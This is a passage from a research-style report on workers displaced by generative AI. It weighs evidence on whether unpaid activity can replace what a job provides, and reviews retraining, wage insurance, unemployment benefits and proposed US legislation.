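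The proposal could help if it leads doctors to ask patients with insomnia about their work. Patients who can't sleep because their company is replacing their department may benefit from treatment, though they will still need a job. But the proposed condition's symptoms overlap with those of ordinary anxiety and depression, and none of the AI studies above shows that they form a separate condition. The commentary in Psychiatric Times warns against turning an understandable reaction to a real threat into a medical problem.

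## Can other activity give people what a job gave them?

Other activity can give displaced workers some of what a job gave them, mainly company and a sense of purpose, but it is much less likely to give them the social standing that people of working age get from a job. The evidence comes from two experiments with paid work, surveys of unemployed people, and a philosophical argument about whether anyone needs a job to live well.

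### Jobs, income, work and meaningful activity

A job is a position that a person is paid to fill. Income is money from any source. Work in the broad sense is effort that produces something useful, paid or not, so it includes raising children and mending a neighbor's roof. Meaningful activity is purposeful effort that a person values, and a job is only one source of it.

A laid-off claims handler might receive severance pay, which is an income without a job. She might also look after her father, which is work without an income, and sing in a choir, which means a lot to her but isn't work. A colleague who kept his job might write reports that he thinks nobody reads, so he would have a job and an income but little meaningful activity.

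Something that replaces one of the four may not replace the others. A monthly check would cover the claims handler's rent but give her no reason to get up, while volunteering might give her a reason to get up but no money for rent.

A displaced worker's sense of loss depends on what the job meant to the worker, whatever outsiders think of it. The anthropologist David Graeber argued that many people hold "bullshit jobs" that they themselves find pointless. If he is right, many displaced workers lose little besides their pay. But workers tend to see their jobs more favorably than academics do. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 94 percent of people in jobs that sociologists had regarded as useless or alienating considered their work meaningful, though some may have been reluctant to admit otherwise.

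### The argument that people can find meaning without a job

The philosopher John Danaher defends life without jobs in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). Scripter (2026) summarizes and then criticizes his argument in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* Danaher defines work as using a skill for economic reward. Besides money, it lets people achieve excellence, contribute to society, belong to a community and gain status. He argues that people can get these goods without being paid, and already do through hobbies and volunteering, but that paid work takes up time they could spend this way. If machines did that work, people could pursue the same goods without a boss. Danaher also thinks paid employment is "structurally bad," partly because it gives most people little control over what they do.

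The economist Daniel Susskind says that jobs may seem so meaningful only because adults spend so much of their lives in them, and that people who grew up in a society organized around something else would find meaning in that instead.

Danaher's claim about time is the easiest to test. Marienthal seems to count against it, since the unemployed villagers had plenty of free time but borrowed fewer library books. However, they were poor, and everyone around them thought a healthy adult should have a job. Danaher is writing about people who have enough money and live among others without jobs.

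A few historical groups come closer to that description. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier describes upper-class women in a Midwestern city whom the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied in the 1980s. Nobody expected them to earn a living, and they spent much of their time raising money for hospitals, the opera and local charities. This work gave them responsibility, company and a respected position, though about a third of them disliked it. One said, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying."

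Collier also describes courtiers at Versailles, who cared about rank and family, and working-class Italian Americans in 1950s Boston, who had jobs but earned respect among relatives and old friends by being loyal and good at conversation. These groups show that people can get status and a full social life from something other than a job. But the groups had strict rules for how members behaved, and most members belonged by birth, so a laid-off worker can't choose to join such a group.

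In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Marinescu summarizes Danaher's worry that if AI does the things that matter, people's own efforts may no longer make much difference, and they may have fewer chances to do something valuable for others. This would affect unpaid activity too. A volunteer who translates letters for refugees contributes less once free software translates them equally well.

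### The argument that other activity can't make up the loss

Scripter accepts that people could in principle live meaningful lives without jobs. His objection concerns people who lose their jobs now, in a society where most adults still work.

People in modern Western countries treat a job as a sign of being a respectable adult, and many of the practical ways to contribute to society run through employers. A person without a job can paint or coach a football team, but will still have the social standing of someone out of work.

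The second part is about the person. Scripter draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of a ground project, a long commitment that gives someone a reason to go on living. People build these commitments over many years and can't swap them at will. If self-driving trucks replaced truckers, some would lose a way of life as well as a wage. Scripter calls the difficulty of finding a substitute the accessibility problem. For example, a designer who loses her career may not find music or sport rewarding, even if others do, because she has neither the training nor the interest.

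Scripter's argument explains well why telling a displaced worker to find a hobby is poor advice, but he doesn't estimate how many people would be stuck or for how long, and he allows that some would adapt easily. The second part of his argument gives no special reason to prefer a new job over other activity, because a trucker who becomes a warehouse supervisor has lost the same way of life as one who takes up gardening.

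If displaced workers suffer mainly because others expect them to have a job, they should feel better as soon as that expectation ends. But if the main cause is losing a commitment built up over decades, they should go on suffering, because the end of the expectation doesn't change their past.

### What happens when unemployed people retire

When unemployed people retire, they are no longer expected to have a job, but retirement doesn't give them anything new to do. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) followed people in a large German survey as they retired between 1984 and 2009. People who retired from a job were, on average, about as satisfied with their lives as before, while people who had been unemployed for a long time became substantially more satisfied.

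According to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), the increase was about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice the gain that newlyweds report. A long-term unemployed person has about the same free time, income and daily routine just after retiring as just before. Hetschko and colleagues therefore explain the change by people's sense of whether they are living as someone in their position should. If $I$ is the satisfaction a person gets from meeting that standard, then

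$$I(\text{working age, no job}) < I(\text{working age, job}) = I(\text{retired, no job})$$

The three economists wrote in VoxEU that retirement restored life satisfaction to its level before the last period of unemployment. They concluded that most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment comes from the loss of identity.

The size of the gain supports the first part of Scripter's argument but counts against the second, because retirement doesn't return a former trucker to trucking. The result may not apply to younger workers. The people studied had already been out of work for a long time, so some of them may have finished grieving for their old occupation. Retirement also brings a steady pension and an end to job applications, which could improve anyone's mood. Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for changes in people's circumstances, but a survey can't fully separate relief from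 a change of identity.

Much depends on a displaced worker's age. Kathryn Sullivan, who was 63 when she confronted Commonwealth Bank, could have called herself retired and few people would have questioned it, but a programmer laid off at 35 can't do that.

Unemployed people can enjoy their days and still feel that their lives are going badly. *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2021) uses diaries in which British people recorded what they did during the day and how much they enjoyed it. Unemployed people enjoyed their days more, on average, than employed people, who rated work among their least enjoyable activities. But the unemployed were substantially less satisfied with their lives.

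Earlier German research, which Hetschko and colleagues describe, found that long-term unemployed people felt sadder than employed people when both did similar things, but spent more of their time on things they liked. Suppose an employed person spends eight waking hours at work, which she rates 4 out of 10, and eight hours on other things, which she rates 7. An unemployed person rates all sixteen hours 6. The daily averages are

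$$\frac{8 \times 4 + 8 \times 7}{16} = 5.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{16 \times 6}{16} = 6$$

Unemployed people enjoy their day more overall than employed people do, although they enjoy each free hour less. Leisure can therefore make up for the enjoyment people lost with their job without making them feel that their lives are going well.

### When many people are out of work

If unemployment hurts partly because it breaks a social norm, it should hurt less where more people are unemployed. In 2003, the economist Andrew Clark found that in Britain the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs was narrower in regions and periods with higher unemployment. Hetschko and colleagues list similar results from Australia, South Africa and Germany. They also cite Stutzer and Lalive, who measured the norm more directly, by how strongly a region's voters had backed a cut in unemployment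 benefits. The gap in well-being was narrower where fewer voters had backed the cut.

The gap can narrow without unemployed people feeling better. When unemployment is high, people with jobs worry more about losing them. If their average satisfaction fell from 7.2 to 6.8 while that of unemployed people stayed at 6.0, the gap would shrink from 1.2 points to 0.8. The mix of unemployed people also changes, because more people who were doing well before lose their jobs in a bad labor market. These objections apply less to the benefit-vote study, which doesn't rely on the unemployment rate, but regions with a stricter work ethic may differ in other ways too.

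Even if the relief is real, widespread displacement could do more harm in total. Suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 10 percent of the workforce and the cost to each unemployed person falls from 1.2 to 0.8 points. Spread over the whole workforce, the cost goes from

$$0.04 \times 1.2 = 0.048 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.10 \times 0.8 = 0.08$$

In this invented example, each unemployed person suffers a third less, but total suffering is two-thirds higher. The real figures would depend on how quickly attitudes change. Marienthal is a reason not to expect much relief, because most families there were resigned or worse when nearly everyone was out of work, though poverty may explain some of that.

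Displacement by AI may also not make joblessness common in any one place. Brokers, translators and web developers live among people in other occupations, so an occupation could lose half its jobs while most of its workers' neighbors stayed employed. Clark's result concerns regions, and we don't know whether a norm weakens in the same way among former colleagues scattered across a city.

Some philosophers expect widespread job loss to be much worse than the regional studies suggest. Santiago Mejia, whom Scripter discusses, argues that Western societies organize life around work so thoroughly that people would struggle to understand what a good life is without it. The regional studies can't rule this out, because they cover ordinary rises and falls in employment in places where most people still had jobs.

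### Paid work compared with the same amount of cash

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of work from the effect of pay. Hussam and colleagues did so with an experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who may not legally hold formal jobs. They recruited 745 adults who had not worked in the previous two weeks, in 149 blocks of the camps, and assigned the blocks to three groups at random:

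- In 83 blocks, people got a part-time job for eight weeks at 150 taka a day, for three days a week on average.
- In 33 blocks, people got 450 taka a week ($5.30) for answering a five-minute weekly survey, the same amount as the workers earned.
- In the other 33 blocks, people got 50 taka a week for the survey.

The job was to walk around the block four times a day and mark on a sheet of pictures what 15 neighbors were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told workers that the information would help improve aid organizations' services.

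After eight weeks, the workers scored 0.21 higher than the third group on an index of mental and social well-being built from standardized measures. They were also 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed. The people who got the cash without the job scored only 0.06 higher, which could have been chance. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which makes it less likely that they reported better well-being just to please their employer.

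Then Hussam and colleagues offered the workers a surprise extra week and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. Of all the workers, 97 percent wanted the week, 73 percent of those would do it for nothing, and 78 percent of that group still chose the unpaid work when they could have earned 200 taka for a short survey instead:

$$0.97 \times 0.73 \times 0.78 \approx 0.55$$

More than half of the workers gave up about $2.50, roughly the average person's savings, to work unpaid. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 66 percent. This is some of the best evidence that people can value work separately from pay. But everyone had already done the job for two months as paid employees, and no group did it unpaid from the start, so the experiment can't show whether volunteering would have helped as much.

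The researchers also looked at why the job helped, and several of Jahoda's functions did not stand out as explanations. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than people who got cash, and the extra conversations came on days off. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days made no difference, but all the workers had some structure, so this tested only whether a predictable schedule helps. The clearest change was in how much people thought they mattered to their families. Men ranked themselves higher in the family when they had the job and lower when they got only the cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The researchers suggest that the men, as the traditional breadwinners, saw the cash as a handout.

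Refugees who had fled mass killings and had almost nothing to do are very different from laid-off office workers, and Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the size of the effect elsewhere. They also suggest that a job can help without taking up much time, since the one they studied took about seven and a half hours a week. Using British survey data, Kamerāde and colleagues found in 2019 that among people who had been out of work, a job of eight hours a week or less was associated with about as large a gain in mental health as a longer one. That study was not an experiment, and people who choose very short hours may have a pension or a partner's salary to live on.

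Cash on its own seems to have a limited effect on mental health in rich countries too. In a large American trial that Marinescu cites, Miller and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress at first, but by the second year the recipients' mental health was no better than the other group's. The trial did not select people who had lost jobs, and many participants were working, so it doesn't show what would happen to a displaced worker whose lost wages were replaced in full.

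### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

In October 2020, the public employment service in Lower Austria began offering a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the program so that they could evaluate it, as they report in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They matched 62 people in pairs by age, sex, education, health and work history, then chose one of each pair at random to start four months before the other. The early group began work in December, after eight weeks of training. In February 2021, the researchers surveyed both groups, while the later group was still waiting for jobs.

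Some participants found subsidized or ordinary jobs with private employers. Most of the rest joined a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, renovation and childcare for the area. It paid the minimum wage set by collective bargaining, about 1,500 euros a month. Participants could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but everyone who was offered one accepted it.

Kasy and Lehner asked about money and each of Jahoda's functions on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the program had no effect.

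| | Early group | Waiting group | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Social interaction | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Collective purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Every score was higher in the early group, with the largest differences in money and social recognition. The last three differences could be due to chance, because they are small and only 43 people answered these questions. The table also understates the effect of having a job, because the early group had been employed for only about half the days since the program began. If the program affected people only through employment, the effect of a job on social recognition would be about twice the difference in the table.

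Unlike the refugee experiment, the program can't separate the effects of work from those of pay, because it also raised average income from 888 to 1,280 euros a month. It does show that an employment service can create jobs that people value. This matters for displaced workers because a job seems to give some of its benefits even when no private employer would have created it.

Even before they started work, people in the waiting group also did better than similar unemployed people in nearby towns on well-being, status and social inclusion. Knowing that a job was coming may have been enough to improve how they saw themselves. But only about a third of the people in the comparison towns answered the survey, so this result is less certain than the randomized one.

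Neither depression nor anxiety improved by a statistically significant amount in the first few months. Most participants had also been out of work far longer than a typical displaced worker. On average, they had been unemployed for more than four of the previous ten years.

### What unpaid activity provides

Most displaced workers who can't find a job won't get a guaranteed job or cash payments from a trial, so it matters what they can do on their own. In *Symptoms of complicated grief and depression following job loss*, Van Eersel, Taris and Boelen (2022) asked 236 Dutch people who had lost their jobs involuntarily to complete a short survey on five consecutive evenings. Participants reported how long they had spent on six kinds of activity, how useful each had felt, and how well the day had met each of Jahoda's needs.

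Different activities were linked to different needs. Spending time with other people was linked to more social contact and appreciation, while volunteering and studying were linked to more sense of purpose and more contact. Exercise was linked to a better balance between duties and free time. Housework and caring for relatives were linked to slightly more structure. Relaxing, which included time on social media, was linked to less purpose, contact and appreciation. Job hunting had no clear link with any of the needs.

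The links were weak. The strongest one between time and a need was 0.21 standard deviations, for volunteering and studying and the sense of purpose. In practical terms, two more hours of such activity in a day went with a score about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale:

$$0.21 \times 1.1 \approx 0.23$$

where 1.1 is the standard deviation of the purpose score. How useful people thought an activity was had a more consistent link than how long they spent on it. Every kind of activity, including relaxing, went with less depression on days when it felt useful. This fits the Midwestern fundraiser's remark about the illusion of being useful, and it fits the refugee experiment, where the researchers told workers that their data would help aid organizations.

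The diaries can't show which came first, since a person who feels low in the morning may see little point in anything that day. The participants were mostly women, with an average age of 52, and nearly half had lost their jobs for personal reasons such as illness or a labor dispute, so many were not displaced workers in the sense used here. The indirect effects were too small to confirm Jahoda's full account, in which activities help because they meet these needs.

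Volunteering is also linked to a sense of purpose outside Europe. In 2024, the Japanese government began asking people how much ikigai (what makes life worth living) they felt. The economist Stevenson reports in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that ikigai was only weakly linked to income but much more strongly linked to volunteering and taking part in community life. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people at nearly all intellectual tasks.) People with a strong sense of purpose may be more likely to volunteer, so the survey doesn't show that volunteering would give displaced workers that sense of purpose.

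### What other activity can and can't replace

Social contact seems the easiest function of a job to replace, because friends, relatives and volunteer groups all provide it, but it depends on other people being available. Stevenson reports that the average time Americans spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020, and that fewer people go to church or belong to clubs and unions. A worker whose friends were mostly colleagues may have few other sources of social contact.

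People can also find purpose outside a job if they believe that what they do is useful. Parents, carers and regular volunteers often have good reason to believe this. Stevenson cites research in which low-paid workers felt more purpose after they retired, so these workers may gain from leaving their jobs. But the retirees had a pension and a recognized place in society when they left.

The evidence on structure and activity is weaker. The women of Marienthal kept their sense of time because they had households to run, and the Dutch diaries show a slight link between household duties and structure. Neither result suggests that someone who lives alone can easily build a working day without an employer. Judging by the refugee calendars, a schedule by itself may do little.

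Status is the hardest to replace. In the studies above, unemployed people regained it by getting a job, by expecting one soon or by retiring. The Dutch participants felt more appreciated on days when they saw other people, but the survey asked about appreciation from the people around them, and friends can think well of someone strangers look down on. Full-time parents and students may be partly protected because other people don't expect them to have a full-time job, though none of these studies tested this. Those roles aren't open to a 40-year-old with no children at home and no plans to study.

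Savings or a working partner can give people the time and bus fares that other activity requires. Cash can replace lost income, but in the camps it made men feel less valuable to their families. Displaced workers who have always been the breadwinner may therefore need a job for more than the pay, and savings won't protect them from that part of the loss.

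## What helps displaced workers back into work?

Of the measures governments have tried, wage insurance has the best evidence for getting displaced workers back into a job sooner, but that evidence comes from one American program for people over 50. Retraining has raised pay in some studies and made no measurable difference in others. Unemployment benefits and severance help households maintain their spending but seem to do little to raise pay in the next job. Nobody has yet tested any of these measures on people who lost their jobs to generative AI.

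### Retraining

Most federal retraining in the United States goes through local job centers under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. Some visitors get a free course, but many more get only help with their job search. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups to estimate how much the courses add to job-search help. They matched each of about 108,000 periods of training between 2012 and 2023 with someone who had received only job-search help, left the program in the same year, and came from the same broad occupational group.

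In the three quarters after the course, trainees from the more AI-exposed half of occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches, or roughly 14 percent. That gain was about 25 percent smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees who were aiming for a highly exposed job gained only $1,039:

$$1 - \frac{1{,}039}{1{,}470} \approx 0.29$$

The $1,470 is an average for everyone who trained after leaving an exposed job, including those who aimed for another exposed job, so the gap between aiming for exposed and less exposed work is probably wider than 29 percent. In a newer version of Hyman, Lahey and colleagues' paper, which has data up to 2024, the gain for people from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because they moved into less exposed work.

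The comparison group is the weak point because caseworkers decide who gets a course and may pick the people most likely to do well. Trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand, but earnings records don't show how determined someone is. The sample also includes only people with earnings in every quarter observed, so it leaves out anyone who trained and found no work, though the researchers report nearly the same gains without this restriction. Only 22 percent of training spells had complete occupation codes.

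The estimate also starts counting when the course ends. Trainees stayed in the program one or two quarters longer than their matches. Suppose a trainee gives up a quarter and a half of work at $11,000 a quarter, which is about what the exposed group earned before. At $1,470 a quarter, making up that loss takes

$$\frac{1.5 \times 11{,}000}{1{,}470} \approx 11 \text{ quarters}$$

or almost three years, and the data cover nine months. The real cost is lower for people who worked during the course or would have been unemployed anyway.

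Most of the gains came in the years when employers struggled most to hire. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues suggest that a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally pass over. If so, the same courses would help less in the slow hiring of late 2026. But an earlier review of more than 200 evaluations found evidence of larger effects in weak job markets, so the question is unsettled.

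"AI-exposed" also covers more than exposure to chatbots here. The exposure score dates from 2017, and the most common exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job* (2025) that the trainees could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as a regional office closing. She also said she wouldn't tell everyone to take a course based on results for lower-income workers.

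Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are more pessimistic about the same program. They scored participants from −1 to 1, with half the score based on the change in pay and half on whether the new job involved less routine work. The median score was 0.01, practically no change, and this is probably too high because the score leaves out people who ended up unemployed. About 45 percent of participants returned to their old industry and 27 percent to their old occupation. Only about 5 percent got any retraining. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge that less routine work isn't necessarily less exposed to AI, so their score is a better test of how the program handled older kinds of automation.

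#### What the trials show

Random assignment would remove the doubt about whether results reflect who gets chosen for training. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) describes a federal trial in which one group could use only basic job-search services, a second also got more intensive help, and a third could get training as well. Jacobs and Canedy write that past trials of government training found no significant improvement in employment or earnings. A trial like this measures the effect of offering training, which is smaller than the effect of taking it if some people decline and others pay for a course themselves. That could explain part of the gap between the trials and the matched comparison, and selection could explain the rest.

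Sector programs, which train people for a particular local industry and work closely with its employers, have done better. In 2022, the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of WorkAdvance and similar American programs and reported earnings gains of more than 10 percent. These programs screened applicants and mostly enrolled low-wage workers, many of whom moved into better-paid industries. The gains may be smaller for displaced workers such as an insurance clerk with 20 years' experience, who may already have earned more than the new job pays.

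Jacobs and Canedy also found the best results where employers led the training, especially in apprenticeships, although people selected for apprenticeships are not a random sample. Apprenticeships made up 2 percent of the federal program's training in 2023–24.

#### Workers displaced by trade

The longest follow-up of retrained displaced workers comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that paid for training and up to three years of extended unemployment benefits for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. The Labor Department assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved more petitions than others. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, treated the assignment as close to random. Suppose lenient investigators approve 70 percent of petitions and strict ones 60 percent, and workers whose cases go to the lenient ones earn $5,000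 more on average over ten years. The effect per approved worker is then

$$\frac{\$5{,}000}{0.70 - 0.60} = \$50{,}000$$

The approval rates are made up, but $50,000 is Hyman's estimate. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of the decade, so the program moved workers back toward their old earnings path for a while but did not raise their pay permanently.

An official evaluation found worse results. In *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) matched participants with other people who had claimed unemployment benefits and found that the participants were still earning less four years later. Hyman's design seems more trustworthy, because people who sign up for years of training may have the worst prospects, and matching can't fully correct for that. He also followed workers for longer, which matters when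 training keeps people out of work at first.

### Wage insurance

A displaced worker offered a job at lower pay has to choose between taking the cut and searching on. Wage insurance makes the offer more attractive by paying part of the difference for a limited time. From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance gave workers aged 50 and over this option without requiring them to train. If the old job paid $w_0$ and the new one pays $w$, the worker received

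$$w + \tfrac{1}{2}(w_0 - w)$$

for up to two years. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 job got $5,000 a year on top of the new salary, which cut the loss from 20 percent to 10 percent. Payments stopped at $10,000 in total, so this worker would just reach the limit. People whose new job paid more than $50,000 got nothing.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To account for this, the researchers subtracted the difference at 50 among workers whose trade petitions had failed, who faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance.

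Being eligible for the subsidy raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. By then, eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the subsidy, compared with average earnings of $68,630 among workers just too young to qualify. Most of the gain came from getting back to work sooner. Eligible workers spent 1.26 fewer quarters without a job over the four years.

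Hyman, Kovak and Leive found no sign that the subsidy pushes people into jobs with lower wages or slower earnings growth. Their explanation is that eligible workers accept lower offers but also search harder, and that offers tend to get worse the longer someone is out of work. They also found that the government's savings on unemployment benefits and its extra tax revenue together exceeded what it spent on subsidies.

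These results describe people around age 50 who lost jobs between 2009 and 2013, and they may not hold for a 30-year-old. Less than 0.3 percent of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible for the program, so its recipients had little effect on other people's job searches. If millions were eligible, some would take jobs that other unemployed people would have filled, and the gain to the economy would be smaller than the gain to the recipients.

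Two foreign programs had weaker results. A Canadian experiment required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and few managed it. Germany required workers to apply before starting the new job, and few did. More than 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks, so a deadline like Canada's would have excluded them. Such a deadline would also be bad for workers from AI-exposed occupations, who search longer than others.

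The old American wage insurance rules would need changing to cover office workers. A programmer who went from $120,000 to $80,000 would have got nothing because of the $50,000 limit. Wage insurance also covers little of a long-lasting loss, since the $10,000 maximum is about a ninth of the $91,600 lost by the worker in the earlier 20-year example. It doesn't seem to help people switch industries either, as eligible workers were no more likely than others to do so.

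### Unemployment benefits and severance

Money during a job search mainly helps a household pay its living costs. Manning and Aguirre cite a study that found Danish households cut their spending after a job loss by 30 percent of the income they lost. A family that lost $2,000 a month would spend about $600 less and cover the rest in other ways, half of it from cash and savings.

There is little evidence that a longer search leads to a better job. In the study by Card and colleagues mentioned earlier, severance pay gave people more time to search but did not noticeably raise their next wage. Nekoei and Weber found that nine more weeks of benefits in Austria raised the next wage by 0.5 percent, or about $225 a year on a $45,000 salary. Schmieder and colleagues found that longer benefits in Germany lowered it. Extra time lets people wait for a job that suits them, but employers may think less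 of applicants who have been out of work for longer. Which effect is stronger seems to vary from place to place.

Unemployment benefits are meant to replace income, but most unemployed people in the United States don't get them. Almost 75 percent of unemployed people who might have qualified in 2022 didn't apply, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Some were confused about the rules, and others gave up on a complicated application. New graduates, freelancers and gig workers usually can't qualify at all. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages.

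Because take-up is low, simplifying the application might help more people than raising the weekly payment or adding weeks of benefits, which do nothing for someone who never files a claim.

### Advance notice

Among long-tenured workers displaced between 2023 and 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no statistically significant difference in reemployment between those who got written notice that their job would end and those who didn't, whatever the reason for the job loss. About 45 percent got notice. The share was 58 percent when a plant or company closed or moved, 42 percent when the position was abolished and 32 percent when there wasn't enough work.

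The survey records only whether people had a job on the survey date, though, so it would miss a benefit such as finding work two months sooner. It would also miss any workers who used the notice to leave early and don't describe themselves as displaced. Employers don't give notice at random, either. Notice is most common when a whole workplace closes, which can leave many people with the same experience looking for work in the same town. Notice seems to help when there is another job to move to, as it did for some of the British workers in Miele's study.

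### Should help depend on whether AI took the job?

Help reserved for people displaced by AI would miss most of the unemployed. The Richmond Fed calculates that workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the recent slowdown in people leaving unemployment. Administrators of an AI-only program would also have to decide which layoffs AI caused. Trade Adjustment Assistance investigators had to make the same kind of decision about imports. They could subpoena company records, but still had to use considerable discretion to separate foreign competition from automation. They approved about 61 percent of petitions. In 2021 the program spent $441 million on 21,286 people, about $20,700 each. The Progressive Policy Institute cites an estimate that opening the program to all displaced workers would serve about a million a year for $6 billion, or $6,000 each.

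The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds that nobody knows which occupations will need help. About a decade ago, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists because AI would replace them, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. Subsidizing radiologists to retrain would have wasted public money and, if enough had accepted, harmed patients. The article concludes that "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" and favors fixing unemployment insurance for everyone.

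The same uncertainty affects anyone choosing a course. Job seekers can pick from more than 75,000 federally approved programs but have no data that would let them compare results, and Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 percent of participants end up in low-wage support jobs such as nursing assistant. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues' findings support training for work less exposed to AI, but low exposure doesn't mean a job pays well or employers will be hiring. Apprenticeships partly avoid the forecasting problem, because an employer who pays an apprentice usually has work for them.

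There is still a case for more than ordinary benefits. Equitable Growth notes that unemployment insurance is meant to carry people through temporary downturns, and a translator whose trade has permanently shrunk may need more than 26 weeks of partial pay. Wage insurance is a reasonable compromise because it pays according to how much a worker's wages fell. A translator who takes a large pay cut gets more than a cook who finds a job at similar pay, and officials don't have to establish whether AI caused the job loss.

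### What governments have done

The United States had fewer programs for displaced workers in late 2026 than it had five years earlier. Trade Adjustment Assistance, including its wage insurance, ended in 2022 after sixty years. Members of Congress have since introduced a series of bills about AI and jobs, many of them to create training programs, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The main ones were still proposals in late October 2026:

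| Introduced | Proposal | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Bipartisan reporting bill | Major companies and federal agencies would publish AI's effects on their jobs |
| August 2026 | Representative Greg Casar's bill | A tax on AI use would pay for public jobs if AI caused mass unemployment |
| September 2026 | Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act | A fund paid for by the AI industry would support training and a stronger safety net |
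| October 2026 | Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Minimum standards for unemployment benefits, wider coverage and longer payments in downturns |

*Companies to Publicly Report AI Job Loss Under Bipartisan Bill* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes a bill under which companies would publicly report job losses from AI. This would give researchers better data than employers' press releases, but it wouldn't help anyone find work.

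Casar's bill would tax tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process, and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Like the job guarantee in Marienthal, it would have the state create the work, but on a far larger scale. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) has support from the Teamsters union and a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. One supporter says it would fund paid work that carries a credential, which is closer to the apprenticeships that did well in the federal data than to classroom courses.

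Wyden's bill would address low coverage directly. Benefits could last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). That trigger suits a recession better than the current job market. Job searches in occupations exposed to AI have lengthened while the national rate has stayed far below 8.5 percent, and a few hundred thousand long-term unemployed office workers would barely raise it.

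Wage insurance, the measure with the strongest results, has had more attention from think tanks. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would combine federal wage insurance with better unemployment insurance and more apprenticeships. Robert Litan, who has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s, calls it "transition insurance" in his costed proposal, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026).

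## Will job loss from generative AI follow the pattern of earlier technologies?

After earlier technologies, most displaced workers found other work, often for less pay. Generative AI will probably follow this pattern for at least the next few years, because employers adopt it more slowly than it improves and people still do most physical work more cheaply than machines. This could change if AI took over new kinds of work as soon as they appeared, or if it displaced people faster than other employers could hire them.

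### Why the economy might absorb displaced workers again

Much of the historical case rests on new kinds of jobs. The economist David Autor and colleagues compared lists of job titles over time and estimated that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 did kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. In the task model, these new tasks offset displacement.

This argument depends on people doing the new tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new jobs only recombine small tasks that people already did. Their example is prompt engineering, which consists of deciding what you want, typing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. AI that can do each of those steps could do the new job as soon as it appeared, whereas a mechanical telephone switch could only connect calls. Autor and colleagues also found that since 1980 new work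 has appeared mostly in well-paid professional occupations, where generative AI overlaps most with people's work. Even when new work goes to people, it may not go to the displaced workers, as happened with the telephone operators.

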